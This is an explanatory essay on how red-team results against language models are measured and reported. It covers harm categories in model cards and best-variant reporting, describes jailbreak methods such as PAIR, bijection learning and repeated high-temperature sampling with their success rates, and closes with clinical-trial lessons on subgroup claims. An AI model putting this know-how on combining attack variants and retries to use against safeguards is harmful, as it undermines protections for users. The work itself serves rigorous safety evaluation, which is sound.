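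The categories keep changing. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated disordered eating from self-harm, and merged two child safety categories into one, according to *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's card. Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Sonnet 5 and added a set of conversations on election integrity for Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its test on influence operations with 16 new scenarios, each used to generate ten conversations, and began counting partial help as harmful. The area that accounted for most of Fable 5.1's gap had therefore been a separate category for only five months.

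Such changes are reasonable because methods of misuse change too. But a category can keep its name while its contents or grading become stricter, so scores from two cards are not comparable. Anthropic reduces this problem by including earlier models in each new table and noting that their scores differ from those in previous cards. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single card. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, whose card also has a section on safeguards and harmlessness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

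### Single categories at OpenAI

Developers also quote results for a single category. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure appears in an account of the model's protections against cyberattacks, so the choice of category is natural. The gap is large enough that 40 requests per model would be ample for statistical significance, though 20 would fall just short. Still, readers can't tell how precise the 91.5% is without knowing the number of requests. They also can't assume that other categories improved as much.

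In its safety overview, OpenAI claims more broadly that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teamers. It gives planning violent attacks and committing fraud as examples of requests that the model handles more safely when acting as an agent. In a later note on the alignment tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to any harm category with a success rate of zero.

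### Twenty models and ten domains

Contreras wrote ten safety policies, on subjects such as misinformation, self-harm and impersonation, and used a commercial tool called Aymara AI to generate 25 requests for each. In May and June 2025, 20 models answered all 250, and the tool judged the answers. A check then found inconsistent judging on 24 requests, and removing them left between 20 and 25 per policy. Dropping requests after seeing the responses can shift the results in either direction, but Contreras published the dropped requests, so readers can see what is missing.

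The models' average scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. Average scores varied even more by domain, from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, and the abstract reports both extremes. The paper gives standard deviations but no confidence intervals. The best score any model got on privacy and impersonation was 45.5%, or 10 safe responses out of 22, which has a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 65%.

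Contreras compared the models using an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the variation within groups would explain. The F statistic, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them, was 1.68 for the 20 models (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence that they differ at all. A follow-up test that corrects for multiple comparisons showed no significant difference between any two models, even though the best and worst were 34 points apart.

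Contreras attributes this to having only ten scores per model, but the design of the statistical test matters more. Each model's scores vary widely because some domains are much harder than others, and the test treated all of that variation as noise. Every model faced the same ten domains, so the analysis can subtract out their difficulty, much as Miller recommends comparing two models request by request. Redoing the calculation this way from the published means and standard deviations raises F to about 6.5 (p far below 0.001), and differences of more than about 21 points between two models become significant after correction. Claude Haiku 3.5 is then clearly ahead of the bottom six models. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that scores vary equally in every domain, but it would be wrong to conclude that no model is better than any other.

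The differences between domains are much clearer (F = 37.37, p < 0.001). But this test treats the 20 models as 20 separate measurements of each domain, even though they all answered the same 22 or so requests. It shows that these sets of requests differ in difficulty, but whether privacy in general is a weak point depends on how well those 22 or so requests represent it.

Random variation in which requests were drawn cannot explain the low score. Even if each request either worked on all the models or failed on all of them, leaving effectively only 22 observations, the interval around 24.3% would be about 11% to 45%, far below the overall average of 73.2%. The content of the requests raises a more serious doubt. One request dropped from the domain asked for fictional legal disputes involving a pop star, and another asked what flaws a businesswoman might confess to in a memoir. Contreras acknowledges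 that developers may see the impersonation of public figures as creative or satirical. If the remaining requests are similar, much of what the paper calls a "critical vulnerability" is a disagreement over what models should refuse.

### The "political activities" category

The "political activities" category that Chouldechova and colleagues audited is a clear case of this problem, since only one of its ten requests asked for a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The reported success rate of more than 80% is weak evidence because, when the requests count equally, a model could refuse the clear violation every time and still have a success rate of 90%. The clear violation can add at most 10 percentage points to the rate, and the two harmless requests, which a well-behaved model should answer, can add at most 20. More than 50 points must therefore come from the seven borderline requests, about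 which reasonable people could disagree.

Someone had to read the requests to find this, and reading ten takes a few minutes. None of the statistical remedies would have revealed it. Running each request a thousand times would have produced a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and a confidence interval would have made the estimate look more trustworthy.

Such an audit is possible only when the requests are available. HarmBench publishes its requests, so anyone can check what its categories contain. Contreras keeps most requests private, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass the test, and releases only samples and the dropped requests. Reflection AI plans to release the test suite behind Beam's 15 categories, which would let outsiders check them.

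### How often do developers withhold categories?

No published audit appears to have measured how often red-team reports leave out unfavourable harm categories. An auditor would need to compare the published report with the complete results from before it was written, including any categories the developer later merged or dropped. Usually only the developer has those results.

Reflection AI describes its tests on child sexual exploitation in some detail but gives no success rate for them. It also paid outside specialists for 1,500 hours of red teaming across 13 harm categories, and reports no rates from that work either. Both omissions have plausible innocent explanations. The law limits what testers may do in the child sexual exploitation tests. The company fed the failures the specialists found back into training, so the aim of that work was to find weaknesses, not measure them. The missing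 results could be better or worse than the published ones.

Developers also publish unflattering results. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Beam's lowest score in its own table is on biological weapons, arguably the category where a weakness matters most. These disclosures suggest that developers don't hide every bad result. But readers can't tell what share of bad results is published, because a report that dropped its two worst categories without saying so would look as complete as one that had never tested them.

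## Is it misleading to report the most successful prompt variant?

Testers usually try several prompt variants of an attack before publishing. Reporting only the most successful variant is fair when the claim is about what a determined attacker could achieve. It misleads when readers take the result as typical of the attack, or when a researcher compares one method's best variant with a single try of another.

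### The case for the best result

An attacker who wants one harmful answer can reword a refused request, switch to another template or ask again, and software can repeat this thousands of times. Because failed attempts take so little effort, an average that includes them understates what the attacker can get from the model.

Even the success rate of the most successful variant may understate exposure, since an attacker can use different variants for different requests. On this view, the right measure is the share of requests that at least one variant can break.

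The average success rate across variants can also mislead, because attackers don't pick variants at random. It mostly reflects which variants the testers included, and a developer could lower it by adding variants that never work.

The number of attempts an attacker has depends on how they access the model. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial providers limit the number of requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. Someone who has downloaded a model faces no such limit, so a result that combines many attempts is most realistic for downloadable models.

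### The case against it

The success rate of the best prompt variant is a poor guide to how well the others work. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% when the code was in Python and 74% when it was in Go. If a developer read only the 74% figure and then tested a new safeguard against the Python version, the safeguard would seem to work well even if it did nothing.

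Comparisons between attacks have the same problem. Researchers who propose a new attack often try several settings of it but run each older attack in only one. The new attack then has more chances to do well, and its best result is also inflated by the winner's curse.

Maple and colleagues don't want researchers to stop reporting the best result. They want two further numbers beside it:

Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

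Union Coverage = requests broken by at least one variant ÷ all requests

The Variant Sensitivity Measure is 0 if all variants do equally well, and approaches 1 if one variant works and the rest almost never do. Union Coverage can't be calculated from the variants' success rates alone. It requires each variant's result on each request, because two variants that each succeed on half of the requests may succeed on the same half or, between them, on all of the requests.

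### Two attacks in many variants

Maple and colleagues calculated both measures for two published attacks, using 100 HarmBench requests. In the first attack, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's responses. They tested nine variants of PAIR, combining three rewriting templates (role play, logical argument and appeals to authority) with one, two or three allowed rounds.

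On Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, the best variant was the appeal to authority with three rounds, which succeeded on 69% of requests. The mean over all nine variants was 39.7%, so the Variant Sensitivity Measure is (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69 = 0.425. With three rounds, at least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of requests.

The second attack, bijection learning, teaches the model a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code. Its 36 variants combine six settings for the number of unchanged letters with six for the number of examples. On Mistral-7B, the best variant succeeded on 81% of the 100 requests and the mean across variants was 15.9%, but at least one variant succeeded on each request.

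| Attack and model | Variants | Best | Mean | Variant Sensitivity Measure | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

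Reporting only the best rate would be misleading here, because it is far above what most variants achieve and well below what an attacker could achieve by trying them all. However, these are small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test any leading commercial model. With 100 requests, a rate of 69% also has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure depends heavily on which variants it covers. The nine PAIR variants include attacks stopped after one or two rounds, which few attackers would choose. With three rounds, the templates average 59.0% on Mistral-7B, and the measure falls from 0.425 to 0.14.

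The list matters even more for bijection learning. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 variants never succeeded, and leaving them out raises the mean to 27.3%. The six strongest variants are the ones that leave all 26 letters unchanged, so their "code" is ordinary English. Those six average 65.7%, with a Variant Sensitivity Measure of only 0.19, and together they break 95% of requests. Most of the coverage therefore comes from variants that change nothing. Measuring how much the attack adds would require testing the unaltered requests with the same number of tries.

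### Different variants or just more tries?

Maple and colleagues conclude from the high Union Coverage that the templates complement each other, because different templates break different requests. But repeating any attack also breaks some new requests by chance. The 88% for PAIR came from up to nine responses per request (three templates with three rounds each), while the 69% came from at most three.

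A calculation suggests that extra tries could account for much of the gain. With three rounds, the templates broke 53%, 55% and 69% of requests on Mistral-7B. If their successes were independent, at least one template would break 1 − (0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31), or 93%, of requests. The actual figure was 88%, so the templates' successes overlapped slightly more than independent ones would. If the templates specialized in different requests, the figure should be above 93%.

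Repeating an attack can change which requests it breaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran the same attack three times on the same undefended model, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The correlation between runs in which requests they broke averaged 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results. Grading the same responses twice gave a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement came from the attack rather than the judge. If PAIR's best template were equally inconsistent, running it a second time would raise its coverage from 69% to about 77%.

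The fair control is to run the best single variant as many times as there are variants and compare the two unions. Any remaining advantage for the mixed set comes from real differences between the variants.

### Repeated sampling

Asking the same question repeatedly can also work as an attack. As with Shade's repeated attempts on Beam, if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 1%, this is 63% for 100 attempts and 98% for 392.

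Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their new attack, which leaves the request unaltered and changes the model's sampling settings, such as the temperature. They reported 31% for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But the new attack took eight responses per request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The older attack got one response per request, after its search had finished. The 58-point gap doesn't show which attack is better, because it compares a response chosen from 392 with a single response.

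Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the sampling settings themselves mattered. They took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of 49 succeeded rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made many vulnerable requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but they also raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

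They also tested repetition alone by sending Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 unaltered requests from Chu and colleagues' study 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, which is very high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should be judged by whether it does better than the unaltered request given the same number of tries.

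Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. When Llama 2 7B Chat answered each of 50 unaltered requests once, the success rate was 0% according to all three of their judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% according to the search for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model with detailed instructions. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the rate at about 42%, though without formal criteria.

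Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make an error. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, and its errors are independent, it has a 39.5% chance of marking at least one of 50 harmless responses as a success. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be useless for the best of several hundred. Researchers need to check the judge on the responses it marked as successes, because those include all its false positives.

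### Predicting the effect of more attempts

Putting a published success rate into the formula usually overestimates the effect of more attempts, because some requests are much harder than others. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that sets the request inside a layered science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. The formula predicts 85% for five responses, but the observed rate was 66%. Most of the extra attempts go to requests that nearly always fail or have already succeeded.

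Estimating p separately for each request causes the opposite error. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all of 100 test attempts, which would make its estimated p zero, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The request-by-request method was off by 12.0 percentage points on average, and its predictions were nearly always too low. A method that uses a beta distribution to model how p varies across requests was off by only 1.7 points.

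No modelling is needed for budgets smaller than the number of attempts already made. If a request succeeded c times in n attempts, the chance that a random selection of K attempts includes a success is

1 − C(n − c, K) ÷ C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. For two successes in ten attempts and a budget of three, it gives 53%. Averaging this over all requests gives the success rate for every budget up to n, so researchers who save each verdict can report all of these rates without running anything again. The formula applies only when the attempts are independent, not when each one builds on the last.

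### Rankings that change with the budget

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues compared randomly changing a request's letters with adding text written by a model trained for the task. The random changes did worse against GPT-4.1-mini with one attempt per request but had overtaken the trained model by 15 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

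He and colleagues re-ran 11 attacks with the same limit on the number of responses from the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, with five responses per request, an attack in which a language model searches through a tree of prompts succeeded on 60.5% of the 200 requests, compared with 43.5% for random letter changes. With 100 responses per request, the tree search had lost its large advantage, and the random changes led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The tree search's early lead is clearly significant, but the random changes' later lead is only nine requests and could be luck.

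In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna reversed when both had the same limit on responses. At first, an attack that rephrases the request succeeded 64% of the time and a science-fiction attack 32%. But the rephrasing attack could use up to 25 responses per request, in five separate searches, while the science-fiction attack used one. When both could use at most five, the science-fiction attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rephrasing attack 16%. The lower limit also cut the rephrasing attack from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The researchers tested only 50 requests and did not repeat the runs, but the gap between the attacks shifted by 82 points, which is too much to be mostly luck.

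An equal budget requires a rule for what counts as an attempt. He et al. count every response the target model generates, including refusals, blocked responses and any used to prepare the attack, so a call that returns ten responses counts as ten. They record calls to the attacker's helper models separately, because an attack that uses its helpers more may need fewer responses from the target. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) similarly gives every technique in a group the same number of queries when choosing the strongest.

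A reasonable objection to equal budgets is that a common limit might force a method to work in a way its designers never intended. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reproduces published attacks, keeps each attack's original settings for this reason and reports the average amount of text processed per query beside the success rate. Readers can then see how much text each attack uses, but they still can't rank two attacks that differ in both text use and success rate. A curve of the success rate at every budget addresses both concerns, since readers can find each attack's intended setting and compare attacks at the same number of attempts.

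### Chance variation between runs

Two runs of the same attack with the same budget can give different results. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five downloadable models with five random seeds. In most settings, the highest and lowest success rates differed by up to 20 percentage points, and in one they differed by 50. The paper gives the number of requests as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. If it was 10, one changed verdict would move the success rate by 10 points, so much of this spread may come from using so few requests.

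They also found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. They describe the single-verdict rates as inflated, but requiring ten is severe. A response that gets a harmful verdict 90% of the time would pass only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero stopped its verdicts from varying and eliminated the drop. This solution takes less compute and makes the judge consistent, though not necessarily correct.

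The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across seeds and numbers of verdicts. This is compatible with the reversals above, which came from changing how many attempts each attack had. Random variation from the judge or the seed tends to make a ranking less clear, while unequal numbers of attempts can systematically favour one attack.

Automated searches for vulnerabilities can vary even more. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one search found between 0 and 16 problems depending on the random seed, and the average for that setting was 4.6. The average seemed to settle after three or four seeds, although five seeds in total are too few to be sure. Each seed is in effect another variant, so publishing only the best run is selective reporting even if the prompt never changed.

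### Choosing on one set of requests and measuring on another

A report should give every method the same number of attempts per request, state that number, and publish the best variant's success rate, the mean rate across variants, and the share of requests that at least one variant broke. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, one sentence is enough: "With up to three responses per template, the best of three templates broke 69 of 100 requests, the average template broke 59, and at least one template broke 88." The full list of variants and their rates can go in an appendix, much like a specification curve, which shows a result under every reasonable analysis.

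The term "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use it for both the success rate of the best single variant and the share of requests that at least one variant breaks. In the PAIR example, those are 69% and 88%.

The best variant's measured success rate is still partly inflated by luck if the same requests were used to choose the variant and to measure it. For example, if 36 variants all had a true success rate of 40% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 50% on 100 requests. The bias is smaller when few variants score close to the best, as with bijection learning on Mistral-7B, where it is probably only one or two percentage points.

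Researchers can remove the bias by dividing the requests at random into a selection set and a test set, with the same mix of harm categories in each. They run every variant on the selection set, run only the best one on the test set, and publish the test-set rate as that variant's performance. With 36 variants and 100 requests split equally, this takes 1,850 responses instead of 3,600. The published rate is less precise, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large as if it were based on all 100 requests. Requests built from the same template should stay in the same set, or the test set will partly repeat the selection set.

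Separate sets matter most when a report lists the best variant for each harm category. Suppose nine variants all have a true success rate of 20%, and each category has 10 requests. If the variants' results are independent, the best one in a category will succeed on 40% of requests on average. A table of only the best variants would therefore double the apparent success rate, even if it included every category.

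## What did clinical trials learn about subgroup claims?

Medical researchers have grown wary of claims that a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. Many of these claims came from searching through a long list of groups, and they have often failed when researchers retested them. Doctors still have good reason to look at subgroups, since a drug that helps most patients may do nothing for others.

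### Aspirin and star signs

The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of two treatments for heart attack. Doctors in 417 hospitals randomly assigned 17,187 patients with a suspected heart attack to take aspirin or dummy tablets for a month. Half of the patients in each group also received streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Aspirin clearly worked, reducing the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) by 23%. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin (9.4%) had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to dummy tablets (11.8%).

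The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither*, also divided its patients by astrological sign. Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for those born under Gemini or Libra, with a standard error of 13 points, and to lower them by 28% for everyone else, with a standard error of 5. SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart*, a later account, reports that the team was reluctant to run the extra subgroup analyses others requested, and did the one on star signs first to show why.

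The difference between Gemini and Libra patients and the rest would have passed a routine significance test, since it is 37 points with a standard error of about 14, which gives a p-value below 0.01. But Gemini and Libra are four months apart, and they are only one of 66 possible pairs of signs. By a rough calculation from the trial's figures, if aspirin helped people of every sign equally, the two signs with the worst results would still show almost no benefit on average. Most of the apparent difference therefore comes from singling out the two worst results, an effect known as the winner's curse.

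The researchers concluded that the best estimate of aspirin's effect for any star sign is the overall result. For medical subgroups, they thought the size of the effect might really vary but its direction would usually be the same. Aspirin seemed not to help diabetics or people who had already had a heart attack, but these differences were about as large as those between star signs, and the researchers believed neither result. In another trial, aspirin seemed to help diabetics, though the finding was not significant. In ISIS-2, among patients who had already had a heart attack, 38 of the 1,454 given aspirin had another, compared with 66 of the 1,483 not given it.

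Believing a false subgroup result could have killed patients. The ISIS-2 group estimated that withholding aspirin and streptokinase from patients who would benefit could lead to about 50 avoidable deaths per thousand, while giving streptokinase to patients it couldn't help might cause one or two.

The same trial contains a subgroup finding with much better support. Its protocol, written in advance, named one "most important subsidiary analysis", which tested whether the effect of streptokinase depended on how soon patients received it. The odds of death fell by 35% among patients who entered the trial within 4 hours of the first pain, by 16% among those who entered at 5 to 12 hours, and by 21% among those who entered at 13 to 24 hours. Pooled results from several trials, including ISIS-2, showed a similar pattern, with a 31% reduction within 3 hours and 14% after 6 hours (p < 0.02 for the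 difference). Animal experiments had already suggested that early treatment would work better, so the researchers had reason to expect this result.

Both examples concern whether a treatment's effect differs between groups. A difference in the death rate itself is much less surprising, since heart attacks are deadlier at 80 than at 50. Similarly, a model may well have a higher attack success rate on fraud than on weapons, because developers guard some categories more heavily than others. The medical experience applies most directly to claims such as "our attack beats the older one, especially on fraud" or "this safety fix works on everything except harassment".

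### Amlodipine and heart failure

Star signs are easy to dismiss because there is no plausible reason for them to matter. The heart drug amlodipine is more worrying because its subgroup result looked credible. In the PRAISE trial, 1,153 patients with severe heart failure took either amlodipine or a placebo. The main outcome, death or a hospital stay for a major cardiovascular event, occurred in 39% of the amlodipine group and 42% of the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31).

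The researchers had planned to look separately at patients whose heart failure was "nonischemic", meaning not caused by narrowed arteries. Among these 421 patients, amlodipine reduced the risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001), according to the PRAISE Study Group's *Effect of amlodipine on morbidity and mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (1996). The other 732 patients did not benefit.

This finding had most of the features that people look for in a reliable subgroup result, as Packer, who led the trial, describes in *Experience With the Reliability of Subgroup Analyses in Trials of Interventions*. The team had specified the subgroup in advance and had randomized patients separately within each type of heart failure (stratification). The interaction test, which checks whether an effect differs between subgroups, gave p = 0.004. There was also a proposed mechanism, that these patients had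 spasms in the small vessels of the heart, which amlodipine would relieve, though Packer remarks that "physicians can always think of a mechanism."

Extra measurements on the same patients could not rule out chance either. If chance had put healthier patients in the amlodipine group, they would have had better scans and blood tests as well as fewer deaths. Red-team researchers face the same problem if they try to confirm a surprising result in one harm category by giving the same responses to a second judge. This can reveal the first judge's errors, but the result still depends on the same requests.

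The team therefore ran a second trial, PRAISE-2, with the same dose and definition of nonischemic heart failure. Of its 1,654 patients, 278 died on amlodipine and 262 on the placebo, according to *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013). The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates of death over time, was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.29. A ratio below 1 would favour amlodipine, and the first trial's was 0.54. The new interval rules out a benefit anywhere near that size. Combining the nonischemic patients from both trials gives a ratio of 0.97, or practically no effect.

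The first result might have prompted more caution because it rested on only 119 deaths, compared with 540 in PRAISE-2. The 46% reduction was also for deaths alone, while the reduction in the trial's main outcome was only 31% (p = 0.04) in the same subgroup. However, the PRAISE group wrote in 1996 only that the possible benefit "requires further study", and then carried out that study.

PRAISE-2 ended in 2000, but a full report did not appear until 2013. An editorial quoted on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog praised the researchers for running the second trial promptly but criticized them for the delay in publishing it. In the meantime, doctors could read a full paper on the striking subgroup result but not on the trial that overturned it.

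### How credible are published claims?

Packer concludes from more than 40 years of running heart failure trials that their subgroup effects are "rarely replicated". Wallach and colleagues examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of randomized trials across medicine, as summarized in Maestro Database's *Evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017). Only 46 had the support of a significant interaction test in the trial's own data. Researchers had later tried to confirm just five of those 46, and none of the attempts produced a significant result.

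Five attempts are too few to show that nearly all such claims are false. Even if the retests were perfectly reliable, 0 confirmations in 5 attempts would give a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 43% for the share of claims that are true. Some of the retests may also have been too small to detect a real difference. The clearer finding is that nobody had tried to confirm the other 41 claims.

Sun, Briel and colleagues (2012), in *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials*, judged claims by how the researchers had reached them. They sampled 469 trials published in 2007 in leading medical journals. In 64 of these, the researchers claimed a subgroup effect on the main outcome. The reviewers checked one claim from each trial against ten criteria:

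| Criterion | Claims that met it, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| The subgroup was based on a characteristic measured before treatment | 60 (94%) |
| The researchers tested five or fewer subgroup hypotheses | 28 (44%) |
| They clearly specified the hypothesis in advance | 26 (41%) |
| Earlier related studies agreed | 21 (33%) |
| Related outcomes showed the same pattern | 19 (30%) |
| Indirect evidence, such as laboratory work, supported it | 14 (22%) |
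| The trial randomized patients separately within the subgroups | 13 (20%) |
| An interaction test was significant | 6 (9%) |
| The researchers correctly predicted the direction | 4 (6%) |

The tenth criterion was that an effect be independent of the trial's other subgroup effects. It applied only to the 19 trials with more than one claim, and one of them met it. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four or fewer criteria. Trial authors stated 20 of the claims with conviction, but only three of those met more than five criteria. Claims in the most prestigious journals did no better than the rest.

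These scores measure how well researchers supported their claims, not whether the claims were true. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria come mainly from expert reasoning and have little empirical evidence behind them. The amlodipine claim was wrong even though it would have met several of the criteria, including the significant interaction test that 58 of the 64 claims lacked. Some scores may also be low because the articles left out details.

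Funding may influence which trials report subgroup analyses. In a 2011 paper from the same review, the team found that when the main result was not significant, industry-funded trials were more likely than others to report subgroup analyses. Whatever the main result, they were also less likely to specify their hypotheses in advance or to use interaction tests. A company whose drug fails overall has a reason to look for patients it helped, just as the inventor of an attack with weak overall results has a reason to look for a harm category where it did well. However, the association with funding does not prove a motive.

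### The rules and the reasons for them

Before the *New England Journal of Medicine* published rules on subgroups in 2007, it reviewed how its own papers had reported them. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, examined 97 trials from a single year of the journal and found that 59 reported subgroup analyses. In 40 of the 59, readers could not tell whether the researchers had planned any of these analyses. Only 16 of the 59 reported interaction tests for all their subgroup analyses.

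Two other sets of rules, both now prominent, rest on similar ideas. CONSORT is a checklist for reporting trials, and its 2025 version covers subgroups in an item on additional analyses. ICEMAN is a set of questions for rating how credible a subgroup claim is.

One idea is to test few subgroups, since each test adds a chance of a false finding. Wang and colleagues warn that this is true even when the tests are planned in advance, so planning a long list of subgroups gives little protection against false findings. ICEMAN therefore includes a question about whether the researchers tested only a few subgroup effects or adjusted their analysis for the number tested.

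Researchers should also predict the direction of a difference. Suppose a red team plans to compare how well a new safety fix works on fraud and harassment but does not predict where it will work better. Whichever category shows the better result, the team can explain it by saying that those requests are easy to recognize. If the team had predicted a direction, the opposite result would count against its theory. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists ICEMAN's first two questions as whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction and whether earlier evidence supported the effect.

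The journal's rules require authors to state how many analyses they ran and how many they report, with separate counts for planned and unplanned analyses. Readers need both numbers to judge how surprising a result is. Wang and colleagues commend a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women, which examined four kinds of fracture in subgroups based on 15 characteristics, or 60 analyses. The investigators told readers to expect up to three significant results by chance. A similar statement would help in a red-team report with a long table of harm categories.

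An interaction test is necessary because testing each subgroup separately can make equal effects look different. Suppose a new attack raises the success rate from 20% to 40% on both fraud and harassment. With 100 fraud requests per attack, Fisher's exact test gives p < 0.01, but with 20 harassment requests per attack, it gives p = 0.30. A reporter could write that the new attack "works on fraud but not on harassment", although the gain was the same for both. An interaction test compares the two gains directly, and here it would find no difference. This mistake is common enough that the explanation of the CONSORT item, in EQUATOR Network's *21d. Additional Analyses*, warns against it. Of the 15 trials in the journal's own audit that claimed a difference between subgroups, four relied on separate tests alone.

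The CONSORT explanation also warns against choosing cut-off points to make a result significant. A trial that compares older and younger patients needs a dividing age, and a researcher who tries 60, 65 and 70 has three chances to get a significant result. Where possible, researchers should use the exact ages in a statistical model. Red teams face the same choice when they use a numerical severity score to divide requests into "mild" and "severe".

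Planned and exploratory analyses should appear separately. An exploratory result can be a useful lead, but a checklist in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends labelling it as having little or no immediate relevance to patient care. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, which describes methods used by reviewers for the US Preventive Services Task Force, advises that no significance test is reliable for an effect found after the fact. The *New England Journal* allows a subgroup result in an abstract only if the analysis was planned, used a main outcome, and makes sense in light of all the planned analyses. An attack paper that followed this rule would need more than a high number to put its best harm category in the abstract.

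### The rules applied to a heart device

A recent US decision shows how much these rules can matter. The company V-Wave tested a shunt, a small device that lets blood pass between the upper chambers of the heart, in 508 patients with heart failure. The trial missed its main goal. V-Wave then sought approval only for patients with a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out 40% or less of the blood in its main chamber with each beat. These patients appeared to benefit, while the others appeared to be harmed.

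The FDA, which also regulates medical devices, put the question to an expert panel in December 2025. V-Wave ran the analyses behind its claim after seeing the data, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary Circulatory Systems Devices Panel Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The direction of the result was also a surprise, because V-Wave had expected that both groups could benefit, according to its panel briefing, *Ventura Interatrial Shunt System*.

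An interaction test did show a difference between the groups. But a treatment can help both groups by different amounts, so the panel's statisticians pointed to the Gail-Simon test, which checks whether the effects go in opposite directions. Its result was not significant (p = 0.12). The panel voted 15 to 0 that the evidence did not give reasonable assurance that the shunt was effective, and it called for a new randomized trial.

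The distinction also matters for red-team results. "The new model is safer than the old one, especially on fraud" describes a difference in the size of an improvement. Evidence that the model got worse on weapons is needed to claim opposite effects, as in "The new model is safer on fraud but more dangerous on weapons."

Panel members also worried about how precisely doctors could identify the right patients, because measurements of ejection fraction vary and a patient's true value can change. Harm categories have similarly uncertain boundaries, so a finding about fraud in one study may not carry over to another.

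### Improper subgroups

All of these trials defined subgroups by patients' characteristics before treatment, such as age or medical history. A subgroup defined by something that happens after treatment begins is called improper, because the treatment can affect who belongs to it. Randomization makes the full treatment and placebo groups comparable, but it does not make the treatment and placebo patients within an improper subgroup comparable.

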